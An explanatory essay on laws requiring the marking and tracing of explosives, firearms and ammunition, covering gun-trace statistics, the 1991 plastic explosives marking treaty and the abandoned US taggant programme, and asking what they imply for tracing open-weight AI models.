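# Mandatory Marking of Explosives, Ammunition and Firearms as a Precedent for Open-Weight AI

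## What a traceability mandate requires

A traceability mandate is a law that requires the makers or sellers of a good to mark it or keep records of it so that investigators can later detect or trace it. Governments turn to such laws when a good has large lawful uses and smaller but serious criminal ones. Explosives are the standard example. Around 1980, American mines, quarries, builders and other users consumed about four billion pounds of explosives a year, according to *Taggants in Explosives* (1980), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, then a research office of the US Congress. In 1978 the federal agency in charge of explosives counted 896 explosive bombings. A ban on blasting would be out of proportion to those figures, but marking is meant to give police a lead after a bombing while lawful users carry on as before. Firearms and ammunition also have both lawful and criminal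 uses, and since the 1960s governments have passed marking laws for all three goods, weakened them, or left proposals pending for decades.

AI now has a version of the problem, because anyone can download and alter some powerful models for free. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists tracing such models among the unsolved problems in managing their risks. How far the older laws are a guide depends on what tracing requires, which is easiest to see with guns and bombs.

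### The four links

UNODA, the United Nations office for disarmament, describes tracing as following a weapon from its manufacture or latest import, through the supply chain, to its last legal owner. For a trace to succeed, the item must carry a mark that survives whatever happens to the item, including a thief's attempt to file it off. Someone must recover the item or its remains and read the mark correctly, and a record must link the mark to a person.

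These links multiply. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that 90 percent of the items criminals use carry a mark, that 50 percent of those marks survive, that investigators recover and read 40 percent of the survivors, and that a usable record exists for 70 percent of the marks they read. The chance that a crime ends in a name is then

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.7 ≈ 0.13

Out of 1,000 crimes, 900 involve a marked item and 450 leave a surviving mark. Investigators recover 180 of those marks and get 126 names from them. The share of crimes that yield a name can't exceed the success rate of the least successful step, so with recovery at 40 percent, perfect performance at every other step would still yield only 400 names. Raising marking from 90 percent to 100 would increase the total from 126 names to 140, while doubling the recovery rate would increase it to 252.

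Each rate here is a share of the cases that got past the previous link, and the rate for marking is the share of items used by criminals that are marked, not the share of items sold. Criminals do not draw at random from what makers sell. Even if makers mark 98 percent of their output, the share of marked items among those used in crimes could be far lower if criminals who plan ahead seek out unmarked goods (those that are old, home-made, imported, exempt or altered). A legislature that relies on the 98 percent figure could therefore wrongly conclude that marking is nearly complete.

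The records needed for a trace can be spread across several businesses. The US Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), which traces guns for the police, estimates in its *NTC Public Comments Summary and Responses* that a successful trace passes through 3.5 licensed businesses on average. If four businesses each had a 95 percent chance of keeping a good record (again an invented figure), all four would have one only 81 percent of the time.

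Gun tracing data also show where traces fail. Between 2017 and 2021, American police asked ATF to trace 1,922,577 guns, and ATF identified a purchaser for 77 percent of them. ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) breaks down the failures by reason, and these reasons correspond fairly well to the four links.

| Link | Reason the trace failed | Share of all requests |
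|---|---|---|
| Mark is present | Gun predates the 1968 marking law, or is too old to trace | 3.4% |
| Mark survives | Serial number is partial or obliterated | 2.5% |
| Someone recovers and reads it | Police supplied incomplete or invalid details | 7.2% |
| Record leads to a person | Dealer's record is missing | 5.0% |

The remaining 5 percent or so led to a government body or failed for other reasons. The match is inexact in places, because a gun may be "too old to trace" when its records are gone, regardless of the condition of its markings.

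ATF's 77 percent is much higher than the 13 percent in the invented example, but it covers only guns that police have already recovered. A pistol at the bottom of a river is not counted. Bombs are even harder to trace, because the blast destroys the item and investigators must look for the mark in the debris.

### Kinds of mark

A detection mark shows only that an item is present, while an identification mark links it to a source. In the 1970s American developers worked on both kinds of mark for explosives, using taggants, which are materials mixed into a product so that someone can detect or identify it. The detection taggant was a capsule that gave off a vapour, which an airport machine might sense through a suitcase. The identification taggant was a coded plastic chip meant to survive the explosion. Detecting the vapour requires a working machine already in place where the bag passes,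 but it doesn't require a custody record (the record of who held an item at each step), because a guard can stop the bag without knowing who bought the explosive. The chip is useful only after the explosion, and only if custody records exist to trace it. After Congress returned to the subject in 1996, the National Academies' *Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials* treated detection and identification as separate tasks.

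An identification mark can be a unit mark, which is unique to one item, like a pistol's serial number, or a lot mark, which is shared by everything in a batch. Lot marks are easier for manufacturers to apply, but they leave investigators with a list of buyers instead of one. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that the list for a single batch of explosives might contain anywhere from one to a hundred names. For a 2,000-pound batch of gunpowder, which shops often sell by the pound, it might contain more than a thousand.

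Where the mark ends up also matters. A serial number stays on the gun, so police need the gun to trace it. A microstamp is a code engraved in the gun, usually on the firing pin, which presses it into the cartridge case at each shot. A case left at the scene can therefore carry the code even if the shooter takes the gun away. The same distinction applies to AI, where a mark can be in the model itself or in the text or images it produces.

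### A stolen pistol

All four links can work perfectly and the trace can still fail to identify the person who used the gun in a crime. For example, a burglar might steal a pistol from a woman who bought it from a licensed dealer, and a year later a man she has never met might use it in a robbery and drop it as he runs. If the serial number is legible, the police copy it correctly, and the dealer's records are in order, ATF can complete the trace, but it will lead to the woman who bought the pistol.

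A different kind of mark would be of limited help here. A lot mark would lead the police to her and to everyone else who bought from the batch. A microstamp would let them trace a cartridge case to her without recovering the pistol, which is useful, but it would still not identify the robber. A detection mark works no matter who owns the marked item, but in this case it would have needed a sensor at the door of the shop. The weak point is the custody record, which in the United States normally stops at the last sale by a licensed dealer. Federal law does not require a private individual who sells a gun at a gun show to keep a record of the sale, and a theft creates no record of who has the gun next.

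The buyer of a gun and the person later found with it are often different people. ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis* covers about 825,000 guns traced to a purchaser in 2022 and 2023. The purchaser and the person found with the gun were the same in 12.8 percent of cases and different in 55.8 percent. In the other 31.4 percent, the police had no known possessor. Excluding those cases, the two differed about 81 percent of the time. Not all of these guns were stolen, since people also sell guns privately, give them away, or buy them for someone else. But theft is common. The Justice Department counted nearly 1.1 million firearms reported stolen between 2019 and 2023, and private citizens were the victims in 95 percent of the reports.

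The trace to the burgled woman still has some value. She can tell the police when and where the pistol was stolen, and UNODA considers the purpose of tracing to be finding the point at which a weapon became illicit. The trace succeeded by that standard, though it probably would not satisfy the detective trying to solve the robbery.

### What counts as success

People who argue about whether a marking law "works" often mean different things by the word. They may mean that a legislature enacted the law, that makers and officials carried it out, that it produces completed traces, or that it solves or reduces crime. Evidence that a law works in one of these senses is weak evidence that it works in the next.

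Whether a traceability mandate has been enacted is the easiest thing to establish about it and the least informative. UN member states adopted the International Tracing Instrument, an agreement on marking and tracing small arms, in December 2005. *The International Tracing Instrument*, a later paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, lists persistent problems with identification, marking and records that had kept the agreement from full operation.

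Agencies like to quote completed traces, perhaps because they are easy to count. ATF's completion rate rose from 74.7 percent in 2017 to 79.8 percent in 2023. In a fact sheet defending its tracing centre, ATF (2026) reports over 600,000 requests a year and says roughly 75 percent give investigators a lead. It counts a name or a location as a lead, so this figure seems to be the completion rate described more favourably. ATF says only that traces help solve "thousands" of crimes a year. Even nine thousand would be 1.5 percent of requests. That comparison is rough, because police may request a trace for any investigative reason, and in many cases they presumably already have a suspect.

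Tracing sometimes identifies a suspect quickly. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, in July 2022, ATF traced the firearm he had left behind to its original buyer, whom investigators had not known about. They arrested him within hours. The trace led to the shooter because he was the original buyer, unlike in the case of the stolen pistol.

It is harder to say whether tracing reduces crime, and trace counts cannot settle the question. ATF warns in its *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment* (2023) that the guns police submit are not a random sample of the guns criminals use. A mandate might also prevent crimes without producing a single trace, if marks deter criminals. The Office of Technology Assessment tried to estimate this deterrent effect for taggants and could not, though it thought the drop in hijackings after airports began screening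 passengers was an encouraging sign for detection.

### What an open-weight model is

An AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A developer sets the weights by training the model on large amounts of data. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so the company can watch for misuse, block a user or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by staff at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, uses the narrower term because most developers hold back the training data and the training pipeline.

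Like explosives, open-weight models have many lawful uses but can also be used for crime. Hospitals or firms can run them on their own machines without sending private data elsewhere, and researchers can study their internal workings. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Downloading a model copies all of its weights onto the user's own computer. The developer then cannot see what anyone does with that copy or take it back (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Casper and colleagues compare two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outsiders found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the earlier one. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight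 model with over three million downloads a month. The user also controls the step at which the model picks each next word, so a developer cannot make users keep a mark added at that step. For this reason, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), look to marks in the weights themselves.

Most users change the weights, and for ordinary reasons. Fine-tuning is further training on new data that changes some or all of the weights, usually to make a model better at one job, such as answering in a language the developer covered poorly. It can also remove a model's refusals to help with dangerous requests, and Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of text models for this purpose. Tse and colleagues add that harmless training data can unintentionally weaken the same safeguards.

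Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one, with no further training. In its simplest form it is a weighted average:

new weight = α × (weight in model A) + (1 − α) × (weight in model B)

With α at one half, a weight of 0.80 in one model and 0.40 in the other becomes 0.60 in the merged model. Users merge models to combine different skills, such as those of a model tuned for mathematics and one tuned for German. Merging takes little computation. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, 2026) put the number of merged models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, at over 40,000.

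Quantization stores each weight at lower precision. A weight that took up 16 bits may get only four, which can represent just 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest available value. A model with eight billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to about four and will then run on an ordinary computer. Quantized models are also easier to share, which is likely one reason for their appeal. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of popular models on Hugging Face, takes this into account.

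People stack these changes on top of one another. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 percent of model downloads on Hugging Face go to models at least two modifications away from an original. A pistol that changes owners five times is still one pistol with one serial number, but a model's weights may change each time someone passes it on, and every earlier version can still be in circulation because the previous holders keep their copies. Casper and colleagues note that the people who make these changes often work in different jurisdictions, which makes it hard to decide who should answer for a harm.

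## Marks that make an object detectable: plastic explosives

The rule for plastic explosives is the clearest case of a marking rule that most governments accepted. Under a 1991 treaty, makers must mix in a small amount of a chemical that evaporates easily, solely so that a detector or a trained dog can find the explosive inside a bag.

### Why plastic explosives were hard to find

A plastic explosive is a high explosive mixed with a binder that makes it soft enough to shape by hand. It is waterproof and stable, and it will not go off without a detonator, so it is convenient for soldiers and demolition crews. The same properties let bombers hide it in ordinary household objects.

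Some airport equipment works by sampling the air around a bag for molecules that have evaporated from the contents. The number of molecules available depends on vapour pressure, which is the pressure a substance's vapour reaches in a closed space once evaporation and condensation balance. RDX, the main ingredient of the American military explosive C-4, has a vapour pressure of 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ torr at 25 °C, according to the National Research Council's *Improving the Capability to Detect Explosives* (1998), a study from the research arm of the National Academies. Normal air pressure is 760 torr, so even in a sealed box RDX would make up only

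1.4 × 10⁻⁹ ÷ 760 ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹²

of the air, or two molecules in every trillion. The Council considered it practically impossible for the commercial vapour detectors of the time to find hidden C-4 this way.

Makers can add 2,3-dimethyl-2,3-dinitrobutane (DMNB), which has a vapour pressure of about 2 × 10⁻³ torr, roughly 1.5 million times that of RDX. Air saturated with DMNB contains about three molecules of it per million. These figures are for the pure substances, and a marked explosive contains only a little DMNB, so the real concentration is lower. Based on the difference in vapour pressure, the National Research Council still estimated the improvement in detectability at about a millionfold. A vapour detector needs only trillionths of a gram of the marker, so it can find smaller amounts of marked explosive than machines that use X-rays or nuclear radiation to look for the bulk material.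 Guards can also use vapour detectors on people, while those machines are less suitable for this.

A marker must not evaporate too fast, or it will be gone before the explosive reaches the end of its shelf life. American researchers in the 1970s tried to solve this by sealing very volatile chemicals in tiny capsules. The specialists who chose the treaty's markers avoided capsules by examining 20 to 30 compounds and picking ones that evaporate slowly enough to last for years but that existing detectors could sense. Accidental contamination had suggested this approach. In the late 1970s, scientists noticed that many explosives had picked up a volatile compound, ethylene glycol dinitrate (EGDN), probably in storage or manufacture, and that detectors found these explosives easily.

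### From Lockerbie to Montreal

On 21 December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. British investigators concluded that the bomb was plastic explosive hidden in a radio cassette player. Forensic tests identified the explosive as Semtex, which was made in Czechoslovakia.

The response came through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport. Alejandro Piera Valdés, a lawyer whom ICAO asked in 2025 to review the resulting treaty, describes how quickly it took shape in *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee* (Piera Valdés, 2025). Within six weeks of the bombing, ICAO's governing council urged states to consider an international system for marking explosives. By March 1989 a group of specialists had met and concluded that marking was technically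 possible. In June the UN Security Council told ICAO to speed up. A similar bomb then destroyed UTA Flight 772 over the Sahara, less than a year after Lockerbie. That autumn Britain, where the Lockerbie plane had fallen, and Czechoslovakia, which had made the explosive that destroyed it, jointly proposed a treaty. A diplomatic conference in Montreal adopted it by consensus on 1 March 1991.

The process took less than 27 months. Most international agreements take five to ten years, and ICAO has never finished another treaty so fast.

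Part of the reason is that delegates kept the treaty narrow. Several states wanted it to cover other explosives and to include ways of identifying the manufacturer. The United States, the Soviet Union, China, France and others resisted a wider scope. They argued that all the research and testing had concerned plastic and sheet explosives, and that states would ratify a narrow text sooner. The drafters also rejected a proposal to create new international crimes, with rules on prosecution and extradition.

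### What the treaty requires

ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) covers mixtures that contain a binder, are malleable or flexible at room temperature, and use a high explosive whose vapour pressure at 25 °C is below 10⁻⁴ pascal. Low vapour pressure is what made these explosives hard to detect. RDX's is about 500 times below the limit.

Makers must mix one of the approved detection agents evenly into the explosive during manufacture. The original list had four agents, but states have amended it twice, removing one in 2002 and raising the minimum concentration of DMNB tenfold in 2005.

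| Detection agent | Vapour pressure at 25 °C (torr) | Minimum by mass in 1991 | Minimum now |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMNB | 0.002 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| EGDN | 0.028 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| para-Mononitrotoluene | 0.041 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| ortho-Mononitrotoluene | 0.145 | 0.5% | Removed |

Each state that joins must prohibit the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives and stop them from crossing its borders. It must also ensure that old stocks are destroyed, used up, marked or made permanently harmless. Civilian holders have three years from the date the treaty takes effect in their country, while the military and police have fifteen. The treaty exempts small quantities for research, training and forensic work, as well as explosives already built into military devices such as shells and mines. Military and police authorities may still move unmarked stock across borders for legitimate purposes.

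The treaty needed 35 ratifications to enter into force, at least five of them from states that produce plastic explosives. Without the second condition, it could have taken effect without binding any producer. It entered into force on 21 June 1998. According to ICAO's *Review of the Role of the International Explosives Technical Commission* (2024), it had 156 parties, 25 of which had declared themselves producers. Iran's accession on 30 June 2026, listed in ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026), brought the total to 157. ICAO has 193 member states.

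Congress passed the implementing law in April 1996, and the United States ratified the convention on 9 April 1997. The law, Title VI of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, made it a crime to manufacture, import or possess plastic explosives without a detection agent, with temporary exceptions for existing stocks. For other explosives, Title VII of the same act ordered only a study, as the National Academies noted.

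### Why this mandate passed

Piera Valdés attributes the treaty's speed to political pressure after the two bombings. That pressure explains the timing, but compulsory marking seems to have required both a disaster and a product that was easier to regulate. In April 1995 a truck bomb made from a mixture based on ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, killed 168 people in Oklahoma City. A year later Congress made marking compulsory for plastic explosives but only ordered a study of marking materials like ammonium nitrate. Plastic explosives had the same characteristics before Lockerbie, when no treaty required anyone to mark them.

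One suggested reason is that few companies make plastic explosives, and many of their customers are governments. Events support this fairly well. Horacek, Mostak and Stancl (2001), in *Detection of Plastic Explosives*, report that full-scale production of marked plastic explosives, including Semtex, began in 1991, seven years before the treaty took effect. American production had also switched by the time of the National Research Council study. A few factories could change their formulas before every state had legislated, and an army that wanted marked explosives could order them. But having few makers did not guarantee quick ratification. Russia signed in 1991 and ratified only in 2007.

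Low cost is a weaker explanation as usually stated, since the preferred agent, DMNB, was not cheap. The specialists thought it the best of the four markers on every count except price. The total cost stayed low because the quantity of plastic explosive was small. Around 1980 the United States used roughly four billion pounds of explosives of all kinds a year, and marking all of it at the original minimum of 0.1 percent would have taken four million pounds of DMNB a year. The National Research Council warned that marking cheap bulk explosives could in some cases cost as much as the explosive itself. For plastic explosives, cost seems to have stopped being much of an obstacle by 2005, when a tenfold increase in the required minimum of DMNB went through, although objections from five states would have been enough to defeat it at the first attempt.

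Plastic explosives also have no large group of private users who could have organised against the treaty. Mines, quarries and farms depend on ammonium nitrate, and gun owners who load their own cartridges buy powder by the pound. American industry associations and private groups took strong positions on taggants for those products. The lack of a comparable group for plastic explosives is probably an important part of the explanation, though it is hard to separate from cost, because the explosives with many private users are also sold in large volumes at low prices.

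Of the explanations for why the mandate passed, the hardest to confirm is that it recorded no names. The marker carries no information about buyers, and the conference left out the proposals for identifying manufacturers. But the reasons delegates gave for a narrow treaty were about research and speed, not privacy, and armies buying explosive from a licensed factory had little anonymity to lose anyway. The lack of names may have prevented an argument over surveillance, but the negotiating history does not show that anyone was ready to start one.

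### Have the marks detected anything?

The laboratory evidence is strong, but there is almost no public evidence from actual use. ICAO tried to collect some in September 2021 with a survey that asked its members, among other things, how well current screening equipment detected unmarked plastic explosives. The answers were so poor that the treaty's technical commission could draw no useful conclusions. The commission then recommended an independent study, but ICAO's council declined to pay for one, citing limited resources and more pressing priorities.

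The remaining evidence is expert opinion about how people use the markers. The commission reported in 2022 that explosive detection at airports relies partly on the agents, and that police and forensic laboratories may rely on them partly or totally. ICAO's 2024 review presents these findings but cites no bomb that a marker exposed. That absence proves little by itself, because security services do not publish every interception, and if the markers lead a bomber to abandon a plan, there is no detection to record. But without such cases, nobody can quantify the benefit.

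Piera Valdés nevertheless credits the treaty with a significant improvement in aviation security. His evidence is that most producing states have joined and the supply of unmarked explosive has shrunk. This shows that makers and governments acted on the treaty, but not that the marks caught anyone. He also doubts how fully states have carried it out. In 2000 only fifty states, about 26 percent of ICAO's members, had passed national laws to implement the aviation security treaties. That count covers the treaties as a group, and ICAO has published no comprehensive figures since. A missing law also matters less in a country that makes no plastic explosives, although such a country still has imports and old stocks to control. Andorra, which makes none, declared when it joined that it could not effectively control imported explosives and would buy them from other parties to the treaty, according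 to Verdragenbank's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection*, an entry in the Dutch government's treaty database.

ICAO has no power to inspect factories or confirm that a state has destroyed its unmarked stocks. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, can send inspectors.

### Old stocks, absent states and home-made bombs

The treaty could not remove the unmarked supply that existed when it took effect. Each state's deadline for military stocks falls fifteen years after the treaty takes effect for that state, so it passed in June 2013 for the United States and in November 2022 for Russia, but Iran has until August 2041. Piera Valdés thinks fifteen years may have been too long.

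Some states have never joined the treaty. Israel and Pakistan signed it in 1991 but did not ratify it, and China applies it only in Hong Kong. A state outside the treaty may still mark its explosives, but it has no duty to do so or to get rid of the unmarked explosives it already holds.

Home-made explosives are a larger gap, which no rule for factories can close. Bombers have increasingly turned to improvised devices, which never pass through a licensed plant. The National Research Council warned in 1998 that some explosives will always be unmarked, so a detector's failure to find a marker cannot show that a bag is safe. An alarm is still informative, because DMNB is not expected in luggage, but airports need other equipment as well.

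Defenders of the treaty can reply that making one kind of explosive easier to detect still has value. Before 1991, plastic explosives were powerful and gave off very little vapour, which made them unusually well suited to attacks on aircraft. Equipment of the 1990s could already detect some other explosives without a marker. Someone who cannot obtain unmarked plastic explosive must therefore accept a higher risk of detection or use a substitute, which may be easier to detect, injure its maker, or attract the police before it gets near an airport. Piera Valdés adds that the drafters were responding to a specific threat, and that it would be unfair to judge their work by later threats.

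The reply is sound, but the value it describes depends on how many attackers would have used plastic explosive and could not find a good substitute, which nobody has measured. Detectors have also improved since 1991, and ICAO believes that states and companies can now find unmarked plastic explosives, and many home-made ones, by other means. If so, the marker adds less than it once did.

The treaty's technical commission did not meet between November 2010 and May 2021, and it has not changed the list of detection agents since 2005. In March 2024 ICAO's council decided that the commission had fulfilled its original role, but still described the treaty as useful. The agenda for the October 2026 meeting of ICAO's Legal Committee included whether to abolish the commission or give it new work.

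Extending the treaty to other explosives would be much harder than changing its marking agents or their minimum levels. Once the council proposes such a change to all the parties, it can take effect in about nine months, with 90 days for objections and another 180 days before it applies. The treaty has no similar procedure for amending its articles. Japan proposed one at the 1991 conference, and Germany and the United States strongly opposed it. Covering other explosives would therefore require another diplomatic conference. Piera Valdés expects that conference would take two to three years to produce a text, which each state would then have to ratify.

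## Marks that survive the blast: identification taggants in explosives

The treaty on plastic explosives does not cover identification, so its markers do not help police find a bomber after an explosion. American officials had been working on that problem since the early 1970s. They wanted a taggant that would survive the blast and lead police to the explosive's buyers. The one they chose did well in many tests and contributed to one conviction, but Congress cut off the research in 1980 and has never made identification taggants compulsory. Switzerland began requiring them in 1980.

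### How the code was to work

Since about 1970, federal rules have required American makers to mark each cartridge of high explosive with a code showing who made it, where, and on which date and shift. Makers and distributors record their sales under that code, so when police find an unexploded bomb, ATF can use the records to list the last legal buyers. Package markings helped with 240 traces in 1995, according to the National Research Council's *Containing the Threat from Illegal Bombings* (1998). But an explosion usually destroys the wrapper, so ATF looked for a way to put the same information inside the explosive.

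The leading candidate, from the 3M Company, was a hard plastic chip about 0.4 millimetres across and 0.12 millimetres thick. *Taggant Research Review*, a chapter of the Office of Technology Assessment's 1980 study, describes a chip with eight coloured layers whose order formed the code. After 3M excluded codes with neighbouring colours that are hard to tell apart, about six million remained. One face of the chip contained iron powder, so a magnet could lift it out of the dirt, and the other glowed under ultraviolet light. An investigator would sweep the debris with a magnet, pick out the glowing specks, and read the colours under a low-power microscope. The trace would then follow the same path as one from a cartridge, through ATF's tracing centre to the maker's records, then the distributors' records, and finally the buyers.

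The Office of Technology Assessment based one cost estimate on tagging 419 million pounds of explosives a year. With a new code for every 10,000 pounds, makers would use about 42,000 codes a year, so the supply of six million would last more than 140 years. The harder question was how often a factory could change codes without mistakes. Frequent changes shorten the list of buyers for each code but add work on the production line and in the records.

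Westinghouse developed a rival taggant, a ceramic grain that withstood powerful explosives better than plastic did. It allowed only about 3,000 basic codes, and its grit made some explosives more sensitive unless every grain was coated in polyethylene. Westinghouse withdrew because it feared liability for any grain left uncoated.

### The pilot and a bombing in Baltimore

In 1976 ATF hired the Aerospace Corporation, a research contractor, to run a trial. Between 1977 and 1979 four companies (Atlas, DuPont, Hercules and Independent) added the 3M chip to dynamite, water gels and similar products and sold them through their normal distributors. A 1997 interim report by the National Academies put the total at 6.4 million pounds, while ATF's *Study of Marking, Rendering Inert, and Licensing of Explosive Materials*, also from 1997, gave about 7.5 million. Either figure was only 2 to 3 percent of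 one year's American output of cap-sensitive explosives, which an ordinary detonator can set off. A bomb made in those years was therefore unlikely to contain tags, and only one bombing with tagged explosives went to court.

In 1979 a bomb in a truck in Baltimore killed the driver. The water gel in it came from the taggant pilot program, and investigators found 3M taggant chips at the scene. ATF traced the chips and learned that its suspect had bought the same type of water gel from a dealer in Charleston, West Virginia. The court sentenced him to 30 years. The US Attorney wrote to ATF that the case "succeeded largely because of the discovery of taggants".

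The National Research Council was more cautious, noting almost two decades later that people still debated how much the taggants had mattered to the conviction. ATF's own account mentions the suspect before the trace. If events happened in that order, the taggants strengthened the case against someone police already suspected, rather than identifying him. That is still valuable to a prosecutor. But ATF ran the pilot and had a stake in its success, and a single case can't show how often taggants would help.

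### What the 1980 assessment found

A Senate bill, S. 333, would have required identification and detection taggants in all explosive materials. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs asked the Office of Technology Assessment whether this would work, and the office found that the answer depended heavily on the type of explosive.

The chips survived well in favourable conditions. When testers set off a half-pound stick in the open, they recovered several hundred chips, even with the most energetic standard commercial explosive. Larger charges destroyed more chips, though enough remained after a 25-pound charge to identify the code. In tests, pipe bombs left hundreds of chips when filled with black powder and tens when filled with smokeless powder. But Aerospace calculated that boosters, the small, powerful charges that set off less sensitive explosives, get hot enough to break down the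 plastic.

Evidence on recovery was contradictory. ATF's demonstrations had mostly gone well, but a sheriff's office in Ohio often found nothing in its own tests. In one of them, twenty men searched for an hour and a half in daylight without finding a chip. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore arranged five tests, blowing up four cars and a pickup truck with two pounds of explosive each. Nobody spotted a chip at the scene, but technicians who sorted the debris in a laboratory found between 21 and 28 chips from each vehicle, including one that had burned and been hosed down by firefighters. Aerospace considered 20 enough for a confident reading. The Ohio searchers had apparently searched too much in the field. ATF disagreed, and maintained that trained investigators could read the chips on the spot.

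The need for laboratory analysis limits the usefulness of taggants. The Office of Technology Assessment thought they would help in almost all significant bombings that used commercial explosives, but probably not in cases with no casualties and little damage, because nobody would send the debris for analysis.

The cost depended on how often the code changed and whether the law covered blasting agents. These are cheap, insensitive explosives, mostly ammonium nitrate mixed with fuel oil (ANFO), and they made up about 3.4 billion of the four billion pounds of explosives that Americans used each year. The Office of Technology Assessment priced three versions of an identification programme, in dollars of the time.

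| Version | When the code changes | Blasting agents tagged? | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Once a year for each product | No | $15 million |
| Baseline | Every shift for each product | No | $25 million |
| High | Every 10,000 pounds of explosive, or 2,000 pounds of gunpowder | Yes | About $215 million |

The makers' and ATF's estimates were so far apart partly because makers read the bill as requiring the high version, while ATF had planned something close to the baseline. The baseline would have been affordable. Together with detection taggants, it would have raised the price of cap-sensitive explosives by about 12 percent. In one underground mine that relied heavily on these explosives, the increase would have added 0.1 percent to the cost of extracting coal.

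The most serious difficulty was that the chips reacted chemically with some materials. They passed every test with dynamites, gels, slurries and black powder, but reacted with Herco, a smokeless powder made by Hercules, and with Composition B, a booster material that contains RDX and TNT. In these tests the chips made up half of the mixture by weight, about a thousand times the planned concentration of 0.05 percent, and the temperature reached 120 °C. Gunpowder would not get that hot in storage, but booster material sometimes does during manufacture.

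These conditions follow standard practice, although supporters of tagging criticised them as unrealistic. A high concentration accounts for factory errors that leave chips clumped together. It also speeds up reactions that might otherwise take years to appear in products stored for decades. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that chips should not go into either material until someone had explained the reaction. It also warned that reformulating the chip might require restarting the testing almost from scratch.

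Experts also disagreed about evasion. Almost all explosives specialists believed that bombers could avoid the tags, for example by making their own explosive or switching to untagged ANFO, while nearly all specialists in policing and terrorism believed that most bombers would not bother. In FBI data for 1974 to 1978, vandals, people experimenting with explosives and mentally disturbed people accounted for about three quarters of the bombings with a known motive. This supports the second view for the average bomb, but the most dangerous bombers are also the most likely to plan around the tags.

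### How Congress ended the research

The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that taggants would be useful against most bombers if the remaining problems could be solved. It said Congress could pass a law that would take effect when the technology was ready, wait while ATF continued its work, or drop the idea and look for other ways to fight bombers.

By then the four makers had left the pilot. They cited the compatibility tests and a July 1979 explosion at the explosives maker Goex's plant in East Camden, Arkansas. Goex alleged that taggants in boosters it was reprocessing had caused the blast. The dispute ended in an out-of-court settlement, and nobody established whether taggants were involved.

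In October 1980 a House appropriations subcommittee voted to bar ATF from spending money on tagging. Similar language appeared intermittently in ATF's budget until 1993, and ATF spent nothing on taggant research from 1979 until 1996. The House Appropriations Committee cited the Office's findings and said that the technology was "not sufficiently advanced" to justify either a mandate or more research. Yet the Office had reported that the main obstacle was a lack of testing, which the committee used as a reason to stop the tests. The questions that were open in 1980 were still open sixteen years later, which made the decision hard to review.

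### The makers' objections

The Institute of Makers of Explosives, the industry's trade association, told the National Academies in the 1990s that it supported detection taggants in plastic explosives and a national licence for everyone who buys commercial explosives. It opposed identification taggants, and some of its arguments against them are much stronger than others.

The safety objection to taggants was sound for only some explosives. Swiss makers and importers handled about 50,000 metric tons of tagged explosives between 1980 and 1996 without a reported accident. American factories also made tagged dynamites and gels during the pilot without trouble. But Switzerland produces few types of explosive and no cast boosters, so its record is little evidence about the TNT mixtures that had failed in American tests, and nobody has shown that the chips are safe in those mixtures.

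Explosives makers feared that a tag would lead accident victims and their lawyers straight to them. The National Research Council agreed that taggants could increase the number of lawsuits, but thought bombing victims would struggle to win because a court would probably blame the bomber. Industrial accidents are different, because a badly made tag could be the actual cause. Fear of liability drove Westinghouse out, but Congress could have removed this objection more easily than any other by limiting liability in the law itself.

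The strength of the cost objection depends on the price of the explosive. By the 1990s the manufacturer, now a company called Microtrace, was charging $326 a pound for the finest chips. At 0.05 percent by weight, that is about 16 cents for each pound of explosive:

0.0005 × $326 ≈ $0.16

Tagging would have more than doubled the price of ANFO, which cost about 15 cents a pound, but added only 11 percent to the price of a premium dynamite at $1.50 a pound. Large orders would have brought the price of the chips down, and in 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment had expected mass production to keep the cost below three cents per pound of explosive. Even so, cost was a much stronger reason not to tag ANFO than not to tag dynamite.

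The hardest objection to assess is that taggants could contaminate mined materials, because almost nobody has tested it. Mining uses about 90 percent of American commercial explosives, and the taggant chips may last indefinitely in the ground. Manufacturers of semiconductors and glass told the National Research Council that traces of foreign material could spoil their products. Bits of copper from detonator wires can already make talc unfit for porcelain tile.

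The chips could also mislead the police. If chips from quarry blasting survived in gypsum that was made into wallboard, they might turn up in the rubble of a building bombed with untagged explosives. The National Research Council expected this to be less of a problem with packaged explosives than with bulk ammonium nitrate. The pilot was too short to provide useful data, and Switzerland has no mining industry that could provide it.

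The makers had a good case against tagging everything and a much weaker one against tagging only cap-sensitive explosives. The bill's wording helped them by making the broad version the natural one to attack.

### Gunpowder and the National Rifle Association

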